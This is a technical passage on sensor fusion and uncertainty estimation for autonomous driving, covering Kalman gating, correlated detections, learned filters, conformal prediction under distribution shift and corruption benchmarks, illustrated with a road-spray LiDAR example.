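Here *z<sub>c</sub>* and *z<sub>l</sub>* are the camera and LiDAR readings. If the variances are correct and the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average of the two is more accurate. In the example, the camera gets a weight of 0.25 and the LiDAR a weight of 100. The fused distance is 12.07 m, which places the car 28 m too close, but the system reports a standard deviation of only 0.10 m.

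The formula for the fused variance doesn't contain the readings. The standard deviation would be the same 0.10 m if the camera had also measured 12 m. To notice the conflict, the software has to compare the difference with the stated errors:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z_c - z_l)^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_l^2} = \frac{28^2}{4.01} \approx 196 .$$

If both sensors measured the same object and both variances were right, *d*² would exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time. A value of 196 is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong. It doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because swapping the two readings gives the same value.

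A Kalman filter does the same calculation with the track's prediction in place of one sensor. With the gain *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*) as before, the update is

$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + K(z-\hat x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P.$$

If the prediction is 40 m with *P* = 4 and the spray reading has *R* = 0.01, *K* is 0.9975 and the track jumps to 12.07 m. The new variance is again about 0.01, which makes the mistake hard to correct. If the next camera reading of 40 m arrives before the variance has grown, it moves the track back by only 7 cm.

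### Gating

Trackers usually test a measurement before using it, a step called gating. They compute the innovation, which is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and divide its square by its expected variance, *P* + *R*. If the result exceeds a limit, the tracker discards the measurement. A limit of 6.6 for one coordinate, or 9.2 for two, admits 99% of correct measurements.

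Gating works well if the tracker already has a good track of the car. If the tracker predicts 40 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the spray reading gives a value of about 3,000, and the tracker discards it.

But the LiDAR may detect the spray before the camera detects the car, for example while glare hides the car from the camera. The LiDAR detections then start a track at 12 m, which soon has a standard deviation of perhaps 0.3 m. When the camera recovers and correctly measures 40 m, the gate value is 192. The tracker discards the measurement because the gate tests only whether it fits the existing track, which follows the spray.

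The effect of the rejected camera reading depends on the configuration. In a tracker like the one Osterburg and colleagues built, the reading can start a second track at 40 m. The planner then receives two objects and has to brake for the nearer one. In Autoware, the reading has no effect if an engineer has set the camera's stream not to start tracks.

An understated variance also makes the gate too narrow for real objects. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the detector's stated standard deviation is 0.15 m. The 99% gate then accepts detections within 0.86 m of the prediction. If rain has increased the detector's real standard deviation to 0.6 m, the tracker discards about 20% of the correct detections instead of 1%, and it may lose a car that the detector found in every frame.

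An error that grows slowly can pass the same gate. If a trail of spray lengthens a vehicle's box by a few centimetres per frame, no single innovation comes near 0.86 m. The track follows each small step and can end up a metre away from the vehicle's true centre.

### Counting one reflection several times

A tracker also has to decide whether an object exists. Suppose a detector reports a real object in 90% of frames and reports something at an empty spot in 5%. One detection is then 18 times as likely if the object is real, a figure called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, *n* independent detections change the odds to

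$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times 18^n .$$

With starting odds of 1:99, three detections that each multiply the odds by 18 give odds of 5,832:99, a probability of 98%. That is correct if false detections are independent from frame to frame. If one reflection caused all three, the second and third detections add no evidence, and the odds should be 18:99, a probability of about 15%.

Over more frames, the mistake can outweigh a second sensor that works correctly. If the camera has the same detection rates and reports nothing at the ghost's position, each camera frame multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, while each LiDAR detection multiplies them by 18. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 1.9 per frame, so the probability passes 50% after eight frames, which is less than a second at ten frames per second. If the tracker counted each sensor's evidence only once, the probability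 would stay at 1.9%.

The tracker is also slow to correct itself. After ten LiDAR detections without any contrary evidence, the odds that the object exists are about 36 billion to one. Once the reflection disappears, the probability falls below 50% only after 11 frames in a row without a detection.

Repeated frames make positions look too accurate in a similar way. If *n* measurements each have variance *σ*² and any two have correlation *ρ*, their average has the variance

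$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,].$$

If the error in each frame has a standard deviation of 1 m and is uncorrelated between frames, averaging ten frames reduces it to 0.32 m. With a correlation of 0.9, the error of the average is 0.95 m, but a filter that assumes independence still calculates 0.32 m. High correlation is plausible in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that weather persists for minutes, and a five-minute shower covers 3,000 LiDAR frames.

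Dependent errors can be hard to recognize even in a simulation. Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021), in *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter*, simulated a radar whose distance and angle errors were independent from one measurement to the next. Converting the measurements to *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates made the errors dependent. If the radar measures angles much more accurately than distance and the target is low, most of the error lies in the horizontal plane in both the current frame and the next.

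Greenberg and colleagues also found that such violations change which noise setting works best. They adjusted the filter's noise settings to minimize tracking error on training data, whereas Chiu and colleagues computed *R* from measurement errors. The adjustment improved tracking from radar, video and LiDAR, and even outperformed a filter that used the true noise covariance. But the adjusted values no longer describe the sensor's noise, so engineers would need to check them separately before using them in a gate or a planner.

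### Remedies and their costs

Covariance inflation is the simplest remedy. An engineer multiplies the estimated variance by a fixed factor, or software increases it until it is large enough to account for the disagreement between the readings.

Another option is a noise model with heavy tails, such as Student's t-distribution, which treats large errors as rare but possible. A reading that misses by *r* then costs

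$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)$$

instead of *r*²/2*σ*². The number *ν* sets how heavy the tails are, and the example uses 4. The cost grows so slowly for large errors that a distant reading has little pull on the estimate.

Covariance intersection addresses dependence. It combines two estimates without assuming that their errors are independent:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_l^2}, \qquad \hat x = \hat\sigma^2\left(\frac{\omega z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{(1-\omega) z_l}{\sigma_l^2}\right).$$

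The software chooses *ω* between 0 and 1, usually to make the fused variance as small as possible. If both stated variances are large enough, so is the fused one, however strongly the errors are correlated. Here is what each method does with the spray example:

| Method | Fused distance | Stated standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-variance fusion | 12.07 m | 0.10 m |
| LiDAR variance multiplied by 100 | 17.6 m | 0.89 m |
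| LiDAR variance increased until *d*² = 6.6 | 39.1 m | 2.0 m |
| Heavy tails for the LiDAR only | 39.3 m | 2.0 m |
| Heavy tails for both sensors | 12.0 m | about 0.1 m |
| Covariance intersection | 12.0 m | 0.10 m |

Multiplying the variance by 100 puts the car at 17.6 m, where neither sensor detected anything. Covariance intersection uses only the LiDAR, because for a single coordinate, ignoring the sensor with the larger variance gives the smallest result. It prevents double counting but depends on accurate variances. Even in good conditions, it overstates the uncertainty of independent sensors. Two with a standard deviation of 1 m each should give 0.71 m together, but covariance intersection gives 1 m.

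Two of the methods give estimates close to 40 m, but only because someone assumed that the LiDAR was the faulty sensor. With heavy-tailed error distributions for both sensors, the estimate returns to 12 m, again following the sensor with the smallest stated error. If the true distance is 12 m, the camera is off by 14 of its standard deviations. If it is 40 m, the LiDAR is off by 280 of its own, so under this model a camera error is far more likely.

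Distrusting the LiDAR is also dangerous if a real car cuts in at 12 m and the camera hasn't detected it yet. The numbers are the same as in the spray example, so the two methods that ignored the spray would also ignore this car. A filter needs other information to distinguish the two cases, such as the shape of the point cloud or the weather.

The fourth remedy is to estimate the noise while driving. Majewski and Żugaj (2026), in *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation*, describe the classical Sage-Husa filter, which updates *R* from each innovation *e*. For one coordinate,

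$$R_k = (1-d)\,R_{k-1} + d\,(e_k^2 - P_k),$$

where *d* settles at a small constant. With *d* = 0.05, the filter remembers roughly the last 20 frames, and with *d* = 0.01 the last 100. A short memory follows sudden changes but makes the estimate erratic, while a long one is steady but slow. The difference in brackets can also be negative, so engineers have to impose a minimum variance.

A persistent artifact can cause this adaptation to give the correct sensor less weight. In Majewski and Żugaj's algorithm, the filter computes its gain from the previous *R* and then updates *R*, so without a gate, the first spray reading still pulls the track to 12 m. Further spray readings then agree with the track, and the estimated LiDAR noise shrinks. The camera readings at 40 m now produce large innovations, so a filter that adapts both sensors' noise estimates raises the camera's.

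### Learned filters outside their training conditions

Several research groups have replaced parts of the Kalman filter with neural networks, which could in principle learn when to give a measurement less weight. The tests below mostly involve drones, robots or simulations. Some work does involve cars, such as *Environment-Aware Learning of Smooth GNSS Covariance Dynamics for Autonomous Racing* (2026), which concerns a learned covariance for a racing car's satellite positioning. That covariance describes the error in the car's own position rather than in the positions of other road users.

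KalmanNet, a common design, uses a recurrent network to output the gain *K* directly, without needing noise variances. Its original form doesn't output variances either, so a tracker has none from which to compute a gate.

*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) tested KalmanNet on the recorded path of a ground robot with artificial measurement noise. Halfway through each test, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 m to 2.2 m, a 500-fold increase in variance. An ordinary Kalman filter that kept its old settings became less accurate, and KalmanNet with fixed weights did even worse. Another version of KalmanNet kept learning at every step of the test, even from measurements too noisy to be useful.

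Majewski and Żugaj made a harsher change, training several filters on one simulated chaotic system and testing them on another with a different kind of measurement and twice as many outliers. KalmanNet's average error rose from 0.69 to 29.8. An ordinary filter's error also rose, from 0.65 to 2.9, so the second task was harder in general. Their own design keeps the Kalman equations and lets a network choose only how quickly the noise estimates adapt. Its error was 0.53 on the first system and 0.49 on the second, but those two figures come from a single trained network. Across 100 training runs, the average error on the second system was 0.87 and the median was 0.53, so a few runs turned out badly. Because both systems were simulated and the second changed the motion as well as the noise, these results don't show how large the errors would be in spray on a road.

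Learned filters can fail even when the training data contain the artifact. In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) simulated a radar target with glint, a disturbance that added large errors to 10% of the measurements. Training and test data followed the same rules. For comparison, they used an unscented Kalman filter, a standard variant for curved motion, with fixed noise settings that did not account for glint. The table gives typical position errors.

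| Method | Ordinary measurements | Measurements with glint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar reading without a filter | 52 m | 355 m |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 90 m | 115 m |
| KalmanNet | 53 m | 355 m |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 m | 93 m |

KalmanNet had in effect learned to copy the radar's measurements, which was the better policy for nine out of ten of them but offered no protection on the rest. The researchers' method uses one network to adjust the noise covariances and another to make limited corrections to the gain. It did better than KalmanNet on glint but was somewhat less accurate on ordinary measurements.

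Ko and Shafieezadeh also used recordings from 11 indoor drone flights, always testing on a flight they had left out of training. The standard filter's 95% intervals contained the true value only 2.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for their method. One likely reason for the low figure is that the filter used the same accelerometer readings twice, first to predict the drone's motion and then, added up over time, as the "measured" velocity. The fixed noise settings may also have been too small. All the flights came from one dataset, so the test doesn't show how their method handles a new sensor artifact.

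*Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (Gupta and Guven, 2026) reports that a Bayesian network improved the tracking of simulated drones when radar noise was high. The network receives the correct noise level as an input, which a car in unexpected spray doesn't have.

Another line of work keeps the learned covariance mathematically valid so that gating still makes sense. In *Schur-Neural KF*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that a measurement can't move their filter's estimate by more standard deviations of the prediction than the size of the measurement's normalized innovation. In a simulated vehicle, their method detected and rejected sensor faults better than the others compared. The bound alone would not prevent the jump from 40 m to 12 m in the spray example, because the jump is 14 standard deviations and the normalized innovation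 is also 14. A gate still has to reject the reading.

### Fusion networks that weight sensors by quality

Many recent systems combine sensor data inside a neural network, before there are any bounding boxes to average. The network needs a measure of how good each sensor's data are, and designers have tried everything from simple statistics to learned maps.

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that exchanges features between camera, LiDAR, radar and a special infrared camera. Entropy, which here measures how varied a sensor's values are in each part of the image, controls how much each sensor contributes. The system encodes missing LiDAR returns as zeros, so an area without returns has zero entropy.

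A fusion network trained only on clear-weather recordings was tested on fog, snow and rain from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. It beat other fusion methods by more than 8 percentage points of average precision on difficult objects, which is good evidence that fusion can improve in weather missing from the training data. In the same study, methods that processed each sensor separately could do worse than a single sensor when the weather harmed the sensors unequally.

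Entropy needs no training, so the measure itself doesn't depend on whether the training data included fog. But it measures variety, and false data can be varied too. Snowflakes scattered across a LiDAR image may have higher entropy than a plain wall, and a reflected pedestrian has about as much entropy as a real one. The network also trained only on clear-weather recordings when it learned how to respond to entropy.

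Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used the detectors' own uncertainty, estimated with a variance head and dropout sampling. Each sensor has a small network that processes its scores and uncertainties, and a shared network then rescores the detections. The researchers trained the system on clear recordings and tested it on real dense fog and on images with an artificial bright spot that blinded the camera. The table gives the average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

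| Detectors | Damage | Clear, ordinary fusion | Damaged, ordinary fusion | Damaged, with uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SECOND and RetinaNet | Bright spot on camera | 81.9% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| PointPillars and RetinaNet | Bright spot on camera | 81.8% | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| SECOND and RetinaNet | Dense fog | 48.0% | 31.9% | 35.5% |
| PointPillars and RetinaNet | Dense fog | 43.7% | 27.8% | 37.2% |

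When only the camera was damaged, the uncertainty module brought both systems to within 1.5 percentage points of their results on clear images. It also helped in fog, which harms both the camera and the LiDAR, but precision stayed 7 to 12 points below the clear-weather figure. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and found a statistically significant gain, but the fog test has only 88 scenes, and repeated training can't make up for so few.

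In fog, the camera's average position uncertainty for false detections rose considerably, while the LiDAR's fell slightly. A simple rule that favours the sensor with the lower uncertainty would have shifted weight towards the LiDAR's false detections. The entropy of the LiDAR's class scores was also misleading, because it was lower on average for false detections than for real ones. A score of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a score of 0.5 has 1 bit, so a false detection scored at 0.1 counts as more certain than a real car scored at 0.5. Lou and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each detection with typical real detections from clear weather.

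Their method is also slow, because dropout sampling reduced the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to 6.

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) found that adding a camera to LiDAR-radar detectors brought little benefit or even reduced accuracy in bad weather. Weighting image regions with a learned quality map could make the results worse if the network learned the map only from its detection errors. Park, Jeong and Yoon therefore labeled images as clean, noisy or mixed and trained a network to estimate the reliability of each pixel. The network multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8*r*, where *r* is the reliability between 0 and 1, so even the least reliable pixel keeps a fifth of its influence. Average precision for cars rose by up to 7.4 percentage points over the systems without a camera.

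The reliability labels depend on the other sensors. During training, the system compares camera features with LiDAR and radar features at the same place, and it treats every pair from a clean image as a good match. Park and colleagues note that their clean recordings may still contain radar reflections from indirect paths. If so, the network learns to treat a radar ghost in clear weather as a match for the camera features at that place. The training and test data also come from the same collection of recordings, so the gains probably reflect performance in familiar kinds of weather. As with a variance head, this training does not determine the output for an unfamiliar kind of dirt or glare.

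### When all sensors degrade together

Fusion can only move weight from worse data to better data. Bijelic and colleagues measured LiDAR in a fog chamber with visibility below 50 m and found that its range fell to 25 m, too short to detect a car 40 m ahead. The camera would barely show the car either. Park and colleagues report that in severe weather the LiDAR and the radar can both return only a few points on an object. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may help little if every sensor fails.

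Relative weights also don't show when all sensors become less accurate by the same factor. Suppose fog makes the errors of two sensors ten times as large and the noise model estimates this correctly. Both variances grow by a factor of 100, so the fused distance is still computed with the same weights. Only the fused standard deviation changes, for example from 0.10 m to 1.0 m. A network that passes on a weighted mixture of features without an overall error estimate loses that information.

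## What conformal prediction guarantees when conditions change

A tracker can weight its measurements properly only if their error estimates are about right, and a variance head doesn't guarantee that. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any detector's output into an interval guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate, however poor the detector's own error estimate is. It doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution or need access to the network's internals. But the guarantee holds only if the calibration data resemble the data in use, and they no longer do when a new artifact appears.

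### Turning past errors into an interval

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses held-out examples with known true positions. Suppose an engineer measures the position errors for 19 detected pedestrians, and the three largest are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.45 m. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 18th smallest error, 0.31 m, and the system reports every new position with a margin of ±0.31 m.

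If a new error comes from the same conditions as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all of them are sorted by size. It exceeds 0.31 m only in the top two places, so the interval contains the true position with a probability of 18/20. For *n* past errors and an allowed miss rate *α*, the interval is

$$C(x) = \mu(x) \pm R_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil ,$$

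where *μ*(*x*) is the predicted position, *R*<sub>(k)</sub> the *k*-th smallest error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight past errors, *k* would be 9. There is no ninth error, so the only interval with a 90% guarantee is an infinite one.

This version gives every object the same width. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) also tests a scaled version, which divides each error by the variance head's standard deviation, ranks the resulting ratios, and multiplies the chosen ratio by the standard deviation for each new object. If the chosen ratio is 2.1, a stated standard deviation of 0.15 m gives an interval of ±0.32 m, and 0.6 m gives ±1.26 m. Scaling corrects a variance head whose estimates are all too small by the same factor. But if the head outputs 0.15 m in spray when the real figure is 1 m, the interval would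 still be ±0.32 m and would contain only about a quarter of the true positions.

### What the average hides

The rank argument behind conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that the calibration and test errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions meet this assumption, but it fails when the calibration data come from clear weather and the car then drives through spray, because the large errors come at the end.

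Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all objects. If spray affects 1% of them, the intervals could miss all of those and contain 90.9% of the rest, and coverage would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method which achieves 90% coverage on every kind of input, for every possible distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for each condition they have labeled, if they have enough examples of each.

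The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 19 errors per set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points around 90%, compared with 0.9 points for 999 errors. An engineer who happens to collect 19 easy pedestrians gets intervals that are too narrow from then on.

### How far coverage can fall

Suppose a sensor artifact that is absent from the calibration data affects a share *q* of the objects a car encounters. If the prediction intervals miss the true value for all of these objects but still contain it for 90% of the others, overall coverage is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). When *q* is 1%, coverage is 89.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from the 90% target in a test.

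Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss. It uses the total variation distance *d*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For independent data, with all the calibration examples from one distribution and the new object from another, their result gives

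$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-(2d-d^2).$$

They also mention a simpler bound, which in this case gives 1 − *α* − *d*. If everything except the new artifact stays the same, *d* equals *q*, which allows a comparison with the worst case above:

| Share of affected objects | Coverage if the intervals miss all of them | General bound | Simpler bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89% |
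| 10% | 81% | 71% | 80% |
| 20% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| 70% | 27% | below 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

The general bound is looser here because it also allows the calibration examples to differ from one another. If every detection beside a glass façade is a reflection, both lower bounds on coverage are −10%, which is uninformative because coverage cannot be negative. Barber and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for data that bears no resemblance to the training data.

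An engineer also can't calculate *d* without data from the new condition. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that the loss of coverage can be estimated from unlabeled data. Engineers would then not have to annotate recordings of spray, but someone would still have to make them. The estimate is also unlikely to help with ghosts that look like ordinary pedestrians.

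### Reweighting the calibration data

If an engineer knows how the conditions of use differ from the calibration data, weighting the past errors can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues give each error the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

which is the density of the input *x* in use divided by its density in the calibration data. The new object gets a weight too, and the method treats it as an infinite error. The interval then extends to the point that 90% of the total weight lies at or below.

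For example, suppose 90 calibration errors come from clear air and 10 from spray, and every spray error is larger than every clear-air one. In use, half of the objects are in spray. Without weights, the method uses the 91st smallest error, which is the smallest spray error. The interval then contains the true position of nearly every object in clear air but only one in 11 in spray, so overall coverage is about 55%. With weights, each clear-air error counts as 0.56 and each spray error as 5. The method then uses the ninth smallest spray error, and coverage rises to 82% in spray and 91% overall.

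Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. The correct weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabeled test inputs raised it to 91.0%. A camera image has millions of input values instead of five, so estimating the density ratio used for the weights is much harder.

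If the calibration data contain no spray, *p*<sub>cal</sub> is zero for an object in spray and the weight is infinite. The proof excludes this case by requiring that every kind of input that can occur in use can also occur in the calibration data. Taken literally, the formula puts all the weight on the infinite error, so the interval covers every possible value and at least doesn't understate the uncertainty.

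Practical versions may give a finite interval even when the calibration data contain nothing like the new input. Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs in use. An input with an estimated probability *p* of coming from use gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). One of Tibshirani and colleagues' classifiers gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. If a classifier perfectly separates an object in spray from 100,000 calibration objects in clear air, these limits give the object in spray a weight of 99 and each of the others a weight of 1/99. The infinite error then has only 8.9% of the total weight, so the system gives a finite interval based entirely on errors in clear air.

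A ghost pedestrian, a reflection that the car detects as a person, causes a different failure. If its features match those of a real person, weighted conformal prediction gives it a weight close to 1 and an interval of the usual width. The method assumes that the same input has the same distribution of true positions in calibration and in use, and a reflection violates this assumption.

### Adjusting the interval while driving

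Conditions also change during a drive, and several methods respond by learning from recent errors. Barber and colleagues reduce the weight of each past error by 1% per step. If the last sudden change happened *k* steps ago, coverage then falls short of the target by at most 0.99<sup>k</sup>. With one new error per frame at ten frames per second, this limit drops below 5 percentage points after 30 seconds. In a simulation with two sudden changes and a 90% target, coverage was 83.5% with ordinary conformal prediction and 88.4% with the weighted version.

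Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate itself. After each prediction, the method sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where *α* is the target miss rate, *α<sub>t</sub>* the rate used for the current interval, and err<sub>t</sub> is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size *γ* of 0.005, each miss lowers *α<sub>t</sub>* by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. A lower value gives a wider interval, and below zero the interval is infinite.

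Starting from 0.1, the method's adjustable miss rate falls below zero after 23 misses in a row. At ten frames per second that takes 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 46 m. The interval widens before then, but if all the calibration errors come from clear air, it can't extend beyond the largest of them. An 8 m error stays outside the interval until the rate falls below zero and the interval becomes infinite.

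If the artifact persists, *α<sub>t</sub>* climbs back to zero and the method produces a finite interval that misses the true value, then returns to infinite intervals for nine frames before the cycle repeats. Coverage is exactly 90% because the nine infinite intervals in each cycle include every possible value. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes experiments that calibrate on only the most recent errors, which would let errors from spray enter the calibration set and produce a finite interval of the right size.

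Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of *γ* = 0.005 partly because it kept *α<sub>t</sub>* fairly stable, and in one of their examples they predict stock market volatility once per trading day. A car could use a larger step. With *γ* = 0.05, three misses are enough to make the interval infinite, but a few chance misses in good weather would do the same. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the choice of *γ* and lists several variants that address this problem.

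The method's guarantee covers the long run and holds for any data. Over *T* steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

where *α*<sub>1</sub> is the starting value. With the settings above, this is 181/*T*. The bound is useless for the first 18 seconds of driving and takes half an hour to reach one percentage point.

All of these updates need the true position after each frame. A car has no annotator on board, so it would have to use a substitute, such as its next measurement. That works for random errors, but measurements of a persistent ghost are consistent from frame to frame, like those of the spray in the Sage-Husa example, so the method would count a success and make the interval slightly narrower.

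### Coverage measured in driving studies

Most published driving results come from calibration and test data of the same kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, reports coverage close to its 95% target after conformal calibration. Such results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Ries and colleagues come closer to testing a change of conditions. They put intervals around the four sides of each box in camera images and allowed each side a 10% miss rate, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. Unscaled intervals covered 75% of the boxes on KITTI, 74% on BDD100K and 72% on CODA, a collection of unusual road situations. Coverage exceeded 60% partly because the guarantee allows for the worst case, in which the four sides never miss together.

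The detector used on CODA had been trained on BDD100K, so the images were unfamiliar to it, but the researchers calibrated the intervals on 80% of the CODA predictions and tested them on the other 20%. The 72% result therefore shows that recalibrating on new conditions can restore coverage for a detector trained elsewhere. It doesn't show what coverage a car would get in those conditions with its old calibration. The intervals also compensated for fewer badly placed boxes on CODA than on the other two datasets.

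Two studies of predicted paths kept the old calibration, and they show that a change of scene affects coverage only if it changes the prediction errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated on nuScenes recordings from Boston and tested in Singapore. The 90th percentile of the error barely differed, at 23.9 m and 23.7 m, because the simple predictor assumed constant velocity and ignored the surroundings. However, a guaranteed radius of about 24 m is too large to be much use to a planner. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns was harder, and a method designed for such shifts reached 90.5% coverage.

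In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), intervals calibrated on slow traffic covered 89.7% of slow vehicles and 99.8% of fast ones. Coverage rose because the fast vehicles were easier to predict, although the article presents the result as evidence of robustness. Coverage should fall when intervals are calibrated on an easy condition and tested on a harder one, such as clear air followed by spray.

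### Missed and nonexistent objects

Like coverage for a variance head, all of these figures leave out missed objects and false detections. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies robots that track a target together, computes errors only when the estimator returns a position for the target.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) instead treats a missing prediction as an infinite error, so that missed objects count as errors. But if the detector misses more than about 10% of the calibration objects, the 90% interval becomes infinite, and therefore useless, for every object, including a car in full view. The guarantee also covers only the objects and times that the designer fixes in advance.

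*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* counts missed objects by calibrating the score threshold instead of an interval. The method, conformal risk control, chooses the highest threshold *τ* that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

where *R̂*(*τ*) is the average share of objects missed in *n* calibration images. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the average must be at most 19.2%. The expected share of missed objects in a new image from the same conditions is then at most 20%.

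The researchers applied conformal prediction to an unmodified camera detector. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog when one threshold was used for all weather. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the misses back within the allowed rate but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use directly.

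Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators couldn't distinguish fog from other conditions. The detector produced no box with a usable score for 11% to 18% of the objects, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below that.

According to the article's review of earlier work, most conformal methods for detection don't limit false positives. One method for railway signals enlarges the detected boxes until they cover the missed signals, so it can't work on an image with no detections. The paper on that method states that it doesn't consider false positives.

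Conformal risk control could limit false alarms instead, because raising the threshold reduces them. The calibration images would have to include ghosts at about the rate the car will meet them. The higher threshold would also make the car miss more real objects. For example, a threshold high enough to remove a ghost pedestrian with a score of 0.92 would also remove every real pedestrian with a lower score.

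## What robustness tests can and cannot show

Conformal prediction's guarantee covers only conditions that resemble the calibration data, so engineers need data from fog, snow and other difficult conditions. Few real recordings of these conditions exist. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that these recordings also tend to come from different cities and sensors than the training data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the weather from the effects of those differences. Researchers therefore often use a corruption benchmark, a test set made by applying simulated damage to ordinary recordings. They can compare accuracy on the same frames with and without the damage, so any loss must come from the damage.

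### What the benchmarks contain

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten kinds of damage to nuScenes recordings, each at three levels. These are fog, snow, dark images, overexposed images, motion blur, missing cameras, missing laser points, missing laser beams, and sensors misaligned in time or in space.

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts only LiDAR data. It uses eight kinds of corruption, again at three levels of severity: fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other LiDARs (crosstalk), missing echoes from dark vehicles, and the sparser point cloud of a cheaper sensor.

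Dong and colleagues have the longest list, with 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Four are weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight) and ten are sensor faults such as noise or a blocked view. Three come from motion and two from misalignment. The other eight alter single objects, for example by stretching them or removing some of their points.

Kong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each made a corrupted version of nuScenes and named it "nuScenes-C", so a score "on nuScenes-C" can come from either of two quite different tests.

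| Artifact | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D | Dong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-path ghost | No | No | No |
| Fog | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | LiDAR and camera |
| Falling snow | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | LiDAR and camera |
| Falling rain | No | No, only wet ground | LiDAR and camera |
| Road spray | No | No | No |
| Dirt on a sensor | No | Missing beams, to imitate dust and insects | Blocked part of the LiDAR's view |
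| Glare | Brighter images | No | LiDAR and camera |

None of the three tests includes multi-path ghosts, although two of them simulate the loss of laser points on reflective surfaces. Kong and colleagues weaken or delete the points on a wet road, because water reflects much of the laser pulse away from the sensor. Dong and colleagues delete a patch of points and give a puddle as an example. A real puddle can also reflect the pulse onto a car and back, so that a mirrored ghost of the car appears below the road surface.

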